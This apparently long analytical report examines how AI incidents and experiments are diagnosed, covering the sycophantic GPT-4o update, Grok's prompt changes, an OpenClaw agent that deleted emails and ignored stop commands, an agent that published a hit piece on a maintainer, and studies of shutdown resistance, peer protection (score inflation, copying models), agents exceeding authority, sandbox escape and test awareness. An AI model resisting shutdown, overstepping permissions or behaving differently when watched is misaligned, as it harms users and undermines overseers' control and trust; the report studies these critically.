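A habit spread furthest when the training prompt produced internal activity close to that of the model's default persona, which is how it behaves with no system prompt. The correlation between distance from the default and narrowness, or how confined a habit stayed to its training prompt, was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. A small Qwen model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When the training prompt was a persona called Playful Mentor, which sounds much like Nerdy, the gap between those two rates was 62 percentage points, so the habit stayed mostly confined to that persona.

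The two measures differ, so that result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's account. OpenAI reported proportional increases, and even a large proportional increase in a very rare habit would barely show up as a difference in percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training matters. If a model had first learned the goblin habit with no system prompt, later goblin training under other prompts left a gap of only 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the earlier stage. This fits the idea that goblins in general fine-tuning data would help the habit spread beyond its original personality. Penalising changes to the model's default behaviour confined the habit again, cutting goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5%. However, these models learned directly from examples full of goblins, whereas OpenAI's models began with a reward that slightly favoured goblins.

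Training can also change behaviour in ways that have little to do with its target. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports that general drift, estimated by training on nothing in particular, predicted the side effects of supervised fine-tuning with a correlation of 0.58. The best practical forecasting method, which assumed that a model would behave like others trained in the same way, had a correlation of only 0.32. Developers who attribute a change to one reward therefore need to compare the model with one trained without that reward, since some of the change might have happened anyway.

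### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, the company published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding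 sycophancy in check".

This could happen without any change to the old reward. Suppose the old reward gives an honest answer 3 points more than a flattering one, and two new signals each give the flattering answer 2 points more. The honest answer still leads by 1 point if either signal is added alone, but the flattering answer leads by 1 if both are added. A team that tested each change separately would approve both, which roughly matches OpenAI's account that each change had looked beneficial individually.

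The company hedged most of this. It called the explanation an "early assessment", said that the changes "may have played a part", and had no evidence that memory made sycophancy worse in general. The behaviour improved after the rollback, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem. But the rollback removed all the changes together, so it doesn't show whether the thumbs-up reward was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train and compare versions with different combinations of the changes, and its account doesn't mention doing so.

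The release process failed too. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released the model. The design failed in two places, because the rewards encouraged flattery and nobody had built a check that would catch it.

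### Grok's altered instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, went wrong at least three times in 2025 in ways that the company blamed on instructions rather than training. In May it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt early on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

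If that is right, someone designed the behaviour in without permission. xAI had a guardrail on staff, a code review for prompt changes, but said that it "was circumvented", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised additional checks. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). This time it also published the prompts on GitHub.

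On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update the night before had brought back a set of old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. xAI said it ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the harmful lines (an ablation removes one part to see what changes). It named three: instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to write engaging, humanlike replies. xAI said that together these led Grok to echo hateful material already in a thread.

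This is the right method, and few other companies have described using it on an incident. But xAI gave no counts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether deleting one line stopped the behaviour, whether staff had to delete all three, or how many times they ran each version. Publishing the prompt in May would not have helped much either if other code could still add old instructions to it.

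It is also unclear whether the model itself contributed. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", but xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was less sure. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", although Engadget notes that some of the posts came without any such prompting. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces a post from three days later in which Musk described spending hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

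Both accounts could be true. The old instructions could have triggered the outburst, while the model's training determined how it responded to "not afraid to offend". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, suggested something similar before xAI published its explanation. He said that models learn from unfiltered online text and that the prompt changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Giving the same three lines to several other models would show how much the outburst depended on Grok. If those models stayed polite, the phrase "independent of the underlying language model" would correctly describe the trigger but would be misleading about the cause.

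### The inbox that was too big

The remaining cases have no developer's post-mortem and involve single agents running on OpenClaw, the scaffold behind most of Moltbook. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to check an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot in which Yue told the agent three times in three minutes to stop, but it carried on. Yue had to run to the computer and shut the program down.

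Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the scaffold replaces the earlier part with a summary. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue concluded that the summary had left out the instruction to wait.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, staged a similar situation 100 times. Their agent had to suggest deletions and wait for permission. Once the session passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it, and a scripted message then told the agent to continue without authorising any deletion. No session had an unapproved deletion before compaction, and 30 had one afterwards. Their counts imply the following split:

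| Summary after compaction | Sessions | Sessions with an unapproved deletion | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the rule | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Dropped the rule | 75 | 28 | 37% |

The summaries that kept the rule may have been better in other ways, so the team also ran a counterfactual test. Using the same summaries and mailboxes, they restated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the rule was therefore a cause, but not the only one. In one session the team describes, the summary had also changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and an agent with that summary might well delete things even after a reminder. The 100 sessions came from 20 random starts and five wordings of the message to continue, so they are not 100 independent trials.

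The problem also affects more powerful models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested them on long programming tasks that came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real users working with coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. An agent can check its files to see what it has built, but a rule typed into the conversation exists nowhere else. For the models with the largest context windows, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores, so a developer watching only those scores could easily miss the loss.

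These experiments make Yue's explanation plausible but don't confirm it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had gone through the agent's files to delete every "be proactive" instruction, but told another user that one might have survived. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) adds that when Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". Taken literally, the reply would mean that her instruction had not been lost. But her question contained the instruction, and language models readily agree with a person who is upset, so the reply is very weak evidence.

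It is harder to explain why the agent didn't stop when told to. The messages telling it to stop came after the deletions had started, so a summary written earlier can't have dropped them. The scaffold may have held them back until a running series of commands finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. Only the full log could show which. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* sensibly presents the whole explanation as Yue's report.

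The agent had permission to delete emails, and its only guardrail was an instruction in the chat. Access that let it read and label messages but not delete them would have protected the inbox, whether or not compaction removed the instruction.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh recognised it as the work of an AI agent and rejected it. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

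The agent's anonymous operator later came forward. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog) reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's personality file. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw and switched between models from several companies. The operator had told it to blog frequently. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

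The personality file, SOUL.md, contained blunt instructions but no trick for getting around a model's trained refusals. It described the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The file also had one rule against being "an asshole" and leaking private information, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the behaviour.

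It isn't certain who wrote the file, so the operator may not have designed the behaviour in. OpenClaw's default text includes an invitation for the agent to edit its own personality, and the operator could not say when the lines about not standing down and free speech had appeared. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook. Some lines have spelling mistakes and sound human, while others read like a model's prose. If the agent added the combative lines itself after reading other agents' posts, the attack was partly amplified behaviour, which was possible because nobody was checking the file.

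Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that there was no agent at all. The evidence for autonomy includes 59 hours of continuous activity, long posts produced faster than a person could research and write them, and differences in style between the agent's posts and the operator's. As with the rapid comments on Moltbook, the speed shows that software wrote the text, but a person could still have given it a short instruction beforehand. Shambaugh also acknowledges that the operator's account can't be verified and that the only available activity logs are from GitHub. To support the third possibility, Shambaugh cites a finding that people were behind 54% of activity on Moltbook. This appears to be Li's figure for accounts with irregular timing, which is a much weaker claim.

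A rerun could show whether the published file made an attack likely, though not whether the operator had privately asked for one. An investigator could set up an agent with the file, reject its code in the same words many times, and count how often it attacks the maintainer, then repeat the test with OpenClaw's default file and with each suspicious line removed. Because the operator rotated models, the investigator would have to guess which one wrote the post, or try several.

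The operator left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that when the agent passed on the criticism it was getting, the operator claimed to have said only "You should act more professional". Requiring human approval before publishing would have stopped the post, whoever wrote the personality file.

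### Engineering faults and deeper limits

Permissions and approval steps can prevent incidents like these, but they do not change what the model tends to do. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to make this distinction in *Agents of Chaos*, after 20 researchers had spent two weeks testing OpenClaw agents that had email, chat and broad control of their own machines. They call a failure contingent if better engineering would probably fix it, and fundamental if fixing it may require rethinking how such agents work. Their main example of a fundamental problem is that a language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it cannot reliably tell who is entitled to give it orders.

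They admit that the boundary between the two layers is not clean. Suppose an agent keeps notes in a folder that other people can see. Giving it a private folder is straightforward engineering, but if the agent doesn't keep track of who can see what, it may later copy the same notes into a public channel. The first repair can therefore help to separate the two layers. If the problem continues afterwards, the cause may be the deeper kind of failure, or the repair may simply have been a poor one.

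*AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions* (Boran, 2026) argues that the agents in the study had a weak grasp of boundaries, authority and consequences, and that people gave them real access anyway. Boran says the study does not show agents scheming against their owners, although some readers took it that way. Shapira and colleagues say much the same, so Boran is objecting more to the publicity than to the paper. Boran's title is only half right, though, because several of the failures came from agents too readily following instructions from people who had no authority to give them.

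The agents in the study acted less independently than MJ Rathbun. People started most of their actions, and the agents rarely used their scheduling features to pursue goals unprompted, usually asking for detailed directions instead. Faults in the scheduler may have contributed to this, but the contrast still suggests that Rathbun acted independently partly because its operator had scheduled tasks for nearly everything and told it not to ask. The researchers were looking for any example of a failure, so their cases show that these failures can happen but not how often.

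### How far to trust the person explaining

The people with the best evidence about an incident usually have an interest in what gets blamed for it. Blaming an unauthorised edit or old code let xAI present the model as sound. When Musk blamed the model instead, he promised that the next one would be much better. MJ Rathbun's operator had good reason to play down how much direction the agent received. OpenAI's admission that it overruled its own testers is easier to believe because it made the company look worse.

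First explanations also tend to change. OpenAI replaced its short account of the GPT-4o update within days, and Anthropic later revised its first diagnosis of a group of incidents involving Claude. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first account "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The comparison is fair as far as candour goes, but after an ordinary outage engineers can often restore the faulty setting and watch the service fail again. OpenAI reported no equivalent test.

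Promised fixes are just as hard for outsiders to check. After the Grok incident in July, US lawmakers wrote to xAI asking what had become of the safeguards it announced in May, and whether tests before either update had shown warning signs (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The answers matter for diagnosis as well as accountability. If the May safeguards were in place and working, the old instructions got in by a route they didn't cover, but if xAI never introduced them, the July incident was partly a repeat of the earlier one.

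A detailed and plausible story is still weaker evidence than a test that removes the suspected cause and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. OpenAI published useful numbers about the goblins but no such test of the reward. xAI apparently did test Grok's instructions this way, without publishing the figures. Cost may partly excuse not testing a reward, because retraining a large model without it is expensive and slow. Deleting a line from a prompt and running the model a few hundred times is cheap, so a company that blames a prompt has little excuse for not publishing the results.

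## Experiments that change one agent's instructions or guardrails

Researchers have run this kind of test many thousands of times to study whether models prevent their own shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. Some models prevented the shutdown and finished the problems. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 early runs.

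Palisade then told the models to allow the shutdown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in every run, but o3 and two other OpenAI models sometimes still prevented it. Some commentators interpreted this as the beginnings of a survival drive. Others blamed the instructions, because a model that allows the shutdown can't finish the problems Palisade had also asked it to solve.

### Clarifying which instruction comes first

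Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Neel Nanda, rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and changed the conditions in stages. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro faced | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| An instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
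| The same, plus notice that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The original instructions, with the shutdown moved to after the task | 100% |

The 7% compliance rate makes the problem look worse than it was, because DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next step was to ask for the next problem. A model that paused to save its answers failed. Palisade counted a run as a failure only if the model interfered with the shutdown, so DeepMind's 93% failure rate is not comparable with o3's 79%.

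The version that raised compliance from 84% to 100% also changed two things at once. It gave shutdown priority, and it told Gemini to keep asking for problems, because the model had sometimes done nothing, apparently treating that as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may have come from telling Gemini how to comply.

DeepMind then tested the clarified prompts on o3 and o4-mini to see whether they worked on models other than the one it had written them for. Neither model resisted in 500 runs of each prompt, although DeepMind acknowledged that more runs might reveal a few cases of resistance.

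In a one-week independent project for the training organisation BlueDot, a participant used Palisade's code to run o4-mini 100 times with Palisade's instructions and 100 times with instructions modelled on DeepMind's. Resistance fell from about 15% to zero. The participant changed the system prompt, the user's message and the framing of the questions together, so the result doesn't show which part of the new wording caused the drop.

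### Mixed results across more models

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), Palisade's full study, covers more than 100,000 runs with thirteen models. Some models resisted shutdown much more often than others, and the rate also depended on how strong and clear the shutdown instruction was. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because OpenAI, for one, trains its models to give developers' instructions more weight than users'.

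Stricter instructions mostly lowered the rate at which models resisted shutdown, but not always to zero. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, one version told models that they must allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished, and that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Grok 4's rate, however, rose from 93% to 97% under the stricter wording. The reason is unclear, but chance is an unlikely explanation if Palisade ran each version about 1,000 times, as it did with o4-mini.

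Wording explains part of the disagreement between Palisade and DeepMind. DeepMind tested Palisade's clarified prompts in its own set-up and found them less effective than the prompts it had written, though a human reader would probably find both perfectly clear. But wording does not explain all of it, because Palisade reports that some models still resisted shutdown when it used DeepMind's key sentence, which gave shutdown precedence over all other instructions.

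### Whether the cure reveals the cause

The argument against a survival drive has four steps:

1. If a survival drive caused the resistance, clearer instructions would not remove it.
2. Clearer instructions removed it.
3. So a survival drive did not cause it.
4. The unclear instructions caused it.

Step 1 is reasonable for a strong drive, which should not give way to one sentence in a prompt. A weak preference for staying on might give way, and DeepMind does not rule one out. Its replacement test makes a stronger preference hard to believe in Gemini. But Palisade found that resistance rose in every model it tested when it warned the models that they would never run again. Both results could be right if the warning matters only when it is unclear which instructions take priority. Palisade also thought the models probably took the warning as fiction because it was so unrealistic.

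Step 2 holds for the three models that DeepMind tested with its own prompts, but not for Grok 4 with Palisade's.

The jump from step 3 to step 4 is the weakest part. Suppose the firm with the office agent adds "never send refunds" to the system prompt, and the refunds stop. The old prompt may have encouraged refunds, or the agent may tend to send them whatever the old prompt said, and the new line suppresses that tendency. The firm would see the same result in both cases. In Palisade's early tests, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 never resisted shutdown, even when the prompt didn't tell them to allow it, so the unclear prompt was not enough to cause resistance. The effect also depended on the model, and the two-by-two calculation measures this kind of interaction.

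DeepMind's better evidence comes from the test that moved the shutdown to after the task. The original instructions stayed in place, so no new command could have suppressed a tendency to resist, yet the resistance disappeared. A model with a survival drive should have resisted then too. The remaining explanation is a tendency to put finishing the task first when it conflicts with something else.

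Clarifying a prompt can therefore show that the old wording was a cause of the behaviour. Whether the wording was at fault depends on how a competent reader would have understood it. The DeepMind researchers compare Gemini to a player in an escape room who hears a voice threatening to end the game and assumes that it is part of the puzzle. This is a fair defence of a model that receives a sudden shutdown message with no instructions about it, but a poor one of OpenAI's codex-mini, which prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs after Palisade had told it to allow one even if it had not completed the task. The original experiment's instructions were poorly designed, but some of the models also had a tendency to prevent shutdown that better instructions only partly controlled.

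### What Nanda and Palisade still dispute

Nanda and Palisade both think that much of the models' resistance to shutdown comes from something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than a general wish to survive. Palisade favours the explanation that reinforcement learning taught some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions carefully.

An outside researcher tested a version of this idea by rewriting the prompt as a scoring rule that awarded points for accepting shutdown. In 100 runs per model with this prompt, o3 and o4-mini never resisted shutdown, and codex-mini resisted once. The result fits the idea that these models act as though they are about to be graded. However, the researcher had adjusted the prompt until it worked on two of the three models.

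Nanda no longer regards these experiments as much evidence of general self-preservation. Nanda finds a model that pursues only the goal in its prompt far less worrying than one with its own goal that persists across situations, because developers can add limits to a prompt in plain language. Critics reply that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, so a model could form the same plan anew in each session without any lasting goal of survival. They also doubt that developers can write a separate rule for every harmful shortcut.

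One test of this would replace the specific rule about shutdown with a general instruction to respect the user's intentions. Nanda and at least one critic expect the general instruction to fail in Palisade's set-up. Nanda thinks the situation is so strange that the model can't infer what the user wants, while the critic thinks only an explicit mention of the behaviour will stop it.

More broadly, Palisade argues that anyone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes a particular behaviour, and probably one that produces it. To judge experiments like these, including Palisade's own, readers need to know how many prompts the researchers tried. Palisade says it found shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt.

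### Protecting another model

In Palisade's experiments, the shutdown would have stopped the model from finishing its task. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study in which finishing the task would cause a shutdown. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, led by Dawn Song, gave a model a routine job at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work or managing the files that contained the other model. If the model did the job properly, the company would shut the other model down. A drive to complete tasks should therefore have made models allow the shutdown.

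All seven models in the study sometimes protected the other model instead. They inflated its scores, prevented its shutdown or copied it to another server. Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown in 99.7% of runs when it had a history of working well with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the job and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

The prompts did not ask for any of this, and Song told Kahn that they did not stress the importance of the task either. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage by models trying to avoid shutdown came largely from prompts that emphasised the goal, and that such behaviour dropped to almost nothing without that emphasis. The peer-preservation results therefore need another explanation, as does Anthropic's earlier finding that most of the models it tested still attempted blackmail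 when given no explicit goal.

The researchers still wrote much of the scenario. The models learned about their relationship with the other model from documents in the test environment, and a language model may continue a story about two trusted partners, one of them facing deletion, in a predictable way. The history affected the behaviour, since models protected trusted partners more than uncooperative ones. But all seven models gave even uncooperative partners some protection, so the behaviour did not require a friendly history.

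Song's team also varied whether a peer existed. Gemini 3 Pro prevented its own shutdown in an average of 31% of runs with a peer and 1% without one. This is a large effect from a single change, although adding a peer also adds text about it.

The team does not know what drives the behaviour. Possible causes include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve models. Replacing the threatened model with a human employee facing dismissal would help to distinguish between them. If a model inflated the employee's scores just as readily, an overly broad idea of harm would be the better explanation. If it favoured other models over the employee, that would suggest a different cause. Song said the team had not yet tried this.

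### Agents that exceed their authority

Most office agents will have to decide whether to act or ask first. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports how often agents do things their users have not authorised. The team, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases of this and turned them into 286 tasks, partly by moving a case to a new setting or changing the pressure on the agent.

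Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions that would exceed the agent's authority. In one example, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix but also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account. This would pass a test that measured only whether the agent solved the problem.

The researchers deliberately left the forbidden actions possible, and they made sure that the agent could always finish the task without them. A simulated user was available to answer questions but never volunteered where the limits lay. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three scaffolds, which gives

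286 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 6,864 runs.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate for individual combinations of model, effort and scaffold ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. A language model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with its verdicts on authority 97% of the time.

| Comparison | Runs that exceeded authority | Did the researchers control the difference? |
|---|---|---|
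| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | Yes |
| Forbidden action does direct harm or does not | 17.9% or 20.8% | Yes |
| Malicious text or ordinary pressure in the task | 17.6% or 23.5% | Yes |
| Agent asked the user before finishing or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% | No |

More reasoning made no overall difference to overstepping, which counts against the idea that agents overstep because they haven't thought for long enough. The effect of direct harm was small enough to be due to chance. Ordinary pressure led to more overstepping than malicious text that tried to mislead the agent or order it to break the rules. This may be because developers train models to resist such attacks and pay less attention to ordinary pressure, but the study did not test this.

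The scaffold mattered for some models, although the average across all four models differed by less than two percentage points between the three scaffolds. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in about 14% of runs in two scaffolds and 18.9% in the third. The model was the same in all three, so it can't explain the difference.

Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent had asked a question, after adjusting for the model, scaffold, reasoning effort and subject area. This does not establish that asking prevents overstepping. The agents decided when to ask, so the runs with questions may have involved clearer limits or easier decisions, and the adjustment does not remove differences between individual tasks within a subject area. To test whether asking prevents overstepping, researchers could require agents to ask in half the runs, chosen at random,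 and compare how often they overstep in each half.

The 19.2% measures how often agents overstepped in tasks that Zhang and colleagues built from known failures. They also put some pressure on the agent in each task, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary work, although they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one violation. They counted only the forbidden actions on each task's list, so they may have missed other violations.

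An agent may also break a rule it knows. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that arrange care on behalf of patients, includes a guide explaining when the agent needs consent. Agents broke a permission rule in 29% of runs where they had read the guide and 39% of runs where they hadn't. Reading the guide may have helped even less than this 10-point difference suggests, because agents that look up the rules may be more careful in other ways too.

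### Weakening the sandbox on purpose

Researchers can measure a model separately from its guardrails by leaving the forbidden route open, as Zhang and colleagues did. Anthropic has done the same with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. Something outside each sandbox would help the model finish its task.

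A simple formula shows why the weakness has to be there:

rate of misuse = chance of a gap × chance that the model gets through it × chance that it then misuses what it finds.

A sound sandbox almost never has a gap, so a cautious model and a reckless one both score close to zero. Putting a gap in every scenario ensures that every model faces one, so any difference between their scores must come from the models or from how they respond to being tested.

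The two remaining terms still mix capability with propensity. A model may score well because it never finds the gap, or because it finds the gap and doesn't use it. O'Rahilly and Kaviani therefore distinguish whether a model reaches outside from what it does next. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of scenarios, but then behaved in misaligned ways much less often than earlier models did.

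The best-known figures from Anthropic's weakened-sandbox tests come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Models used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in the following shares of scenarios:

| Model | Scenarios with outside credentials or files used |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

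These figures appear to measure what happened after a model got out, because recent models got out far more than 3% of the time.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% looks like a change in propensity, at least under test conditions, and is unlikely to come from a loss of ability. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of a set of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, and an engineer at Mozilla said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searching for bugs. Such a model should be at least as able as Mythos 5 to find a deliberate weakness. The difference between 3.3% and 3.1% means very little, because reliably detecting a gap that small would take roughly 120,000 runs of each model.

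The same tests can show how much instructions and guardrails matter. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures at deployment reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. These measures include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report weaknesses. This shows that developers can greatly reduce the behaviour without retraining the model but, as with the shutdown prompts, it doesn't prove that missing instructions caused it.

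A low misuse rate in a weakened sandbox doesn't justify leaving real sandboxes weak. Every test run includes a gap, so the test doesn't measure how often real sandboxes have gaps. A model that misuses a gap in 3% of cases could still misuse gaps many times a day across a large company.

### When the model recognises the test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own evidence on this. Investigators used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to review transcripts from automated behaviour tests. They found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test, and that this had affected a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

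cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or by how much. A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in ordinary use. Then

measured rate = (1 − share of tests recognised) × ordinary rate.

If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43% of the sandbox scenarios, its measured 3.1% would imply an ordinary rate of 3.1 / 0.57, or about 5.4%, which is still far below 39%. For the ordinary rate to have stayed at 39%, the model would have had to recognise about 92% of the scenarios. However, the 43% comes from different tests and excludes transcripts in which the investigators could not connect the awareness to a choice, so the share in the sandbox scenarios could be much higher or lower.

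XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, which both had good access to the models, found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

Suspecting a test may sometimes make a model look less safe. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply at once with DeepMind's original shutdown message, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the message was part of the real challenge. The share was 89% among failures that occurred despite an instruction to comply. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't prove that suspicion caused the failures, but they suggest that some models resisted because they interpreted beating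 the shutdown as the goal of the exercise. By contrast, models in Anthropic's blackmail experiments showed more self-preservation when they wrote that they believed the situation was real.

Researchers could also vary a model's awareness of being tested by running the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test. Removing every sign is difficult, and telling a model that a situation is real may make it more suspicious. Restarting the model from records of real incidents and sampling new responses avoids some artificial detail, although the model may still notice that something is wrong.

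## Experiments on groups of interacting agents

Testing one agent at a time can't show what a group will do. In the basic experiment on groups, researchers therefore run agents alone and then together, and attribute the difference to interaction. The amplification ratio is based on this comparison. The result can depend on whether the lone agents start with empty memories or with a record of a group's messages.

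### How 24 agents settled on a name

One of the cleanest examples is the naming game, in which pairs of players try to pick the same name without discussing it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran it with groups of 24 agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025. All the agents in a group used the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama.

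At each step, the software picked two agents at random and asked each to choose one of ten letters, listed in random order. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five rounds, including its own choice, its partner's choice and the points. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention that partners changed or that there was a group. No reward depended on agreement across the whole group.

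Two agents choosing at random from ten letters match one time in ten, so at the start they can expect to lose points:

0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 per round.

Yet the groups settled on a single letter. With three of the four models, this happened within about 15 rounds, counted across the whole population. Groups using Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed, and so did groups choosing from 26 names.

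### Where the group's preference came from

Some letters won far more often than others, although each should have won about equally often if the letters were interchangeable. In some cases the reason was simple. For example, when the whole alphabet was available, groups always settled on "A" because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it before they had any history.

In games with only two names, Q and M, agents with empty memories showed no statistically significant preference for either name, whichever model they used, but groups of these agents favoured one. The researchers ran 40 groups per model. If both names were equally likely to win, each would win between 14 and 26 times in about 96% of such sets.

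To find the source, Flint Ashery and colleagues measured what a Llama 3.1 agent chose after each likely history. The agent chose M 50.8% of the time in its first round and 48.7% in its second, and began to favour M only in the third. The table compares each two-round history with its mirror image, in which Q and M swap places.

| What the agent remembers | What it tends to do | How often, if that means M | How often, if that means Q |
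|---|---|---|---|
| Two matches on the same name | Repeat the name | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| A failure, then a match | Repeat the name that matched | 100% | 99.6% |
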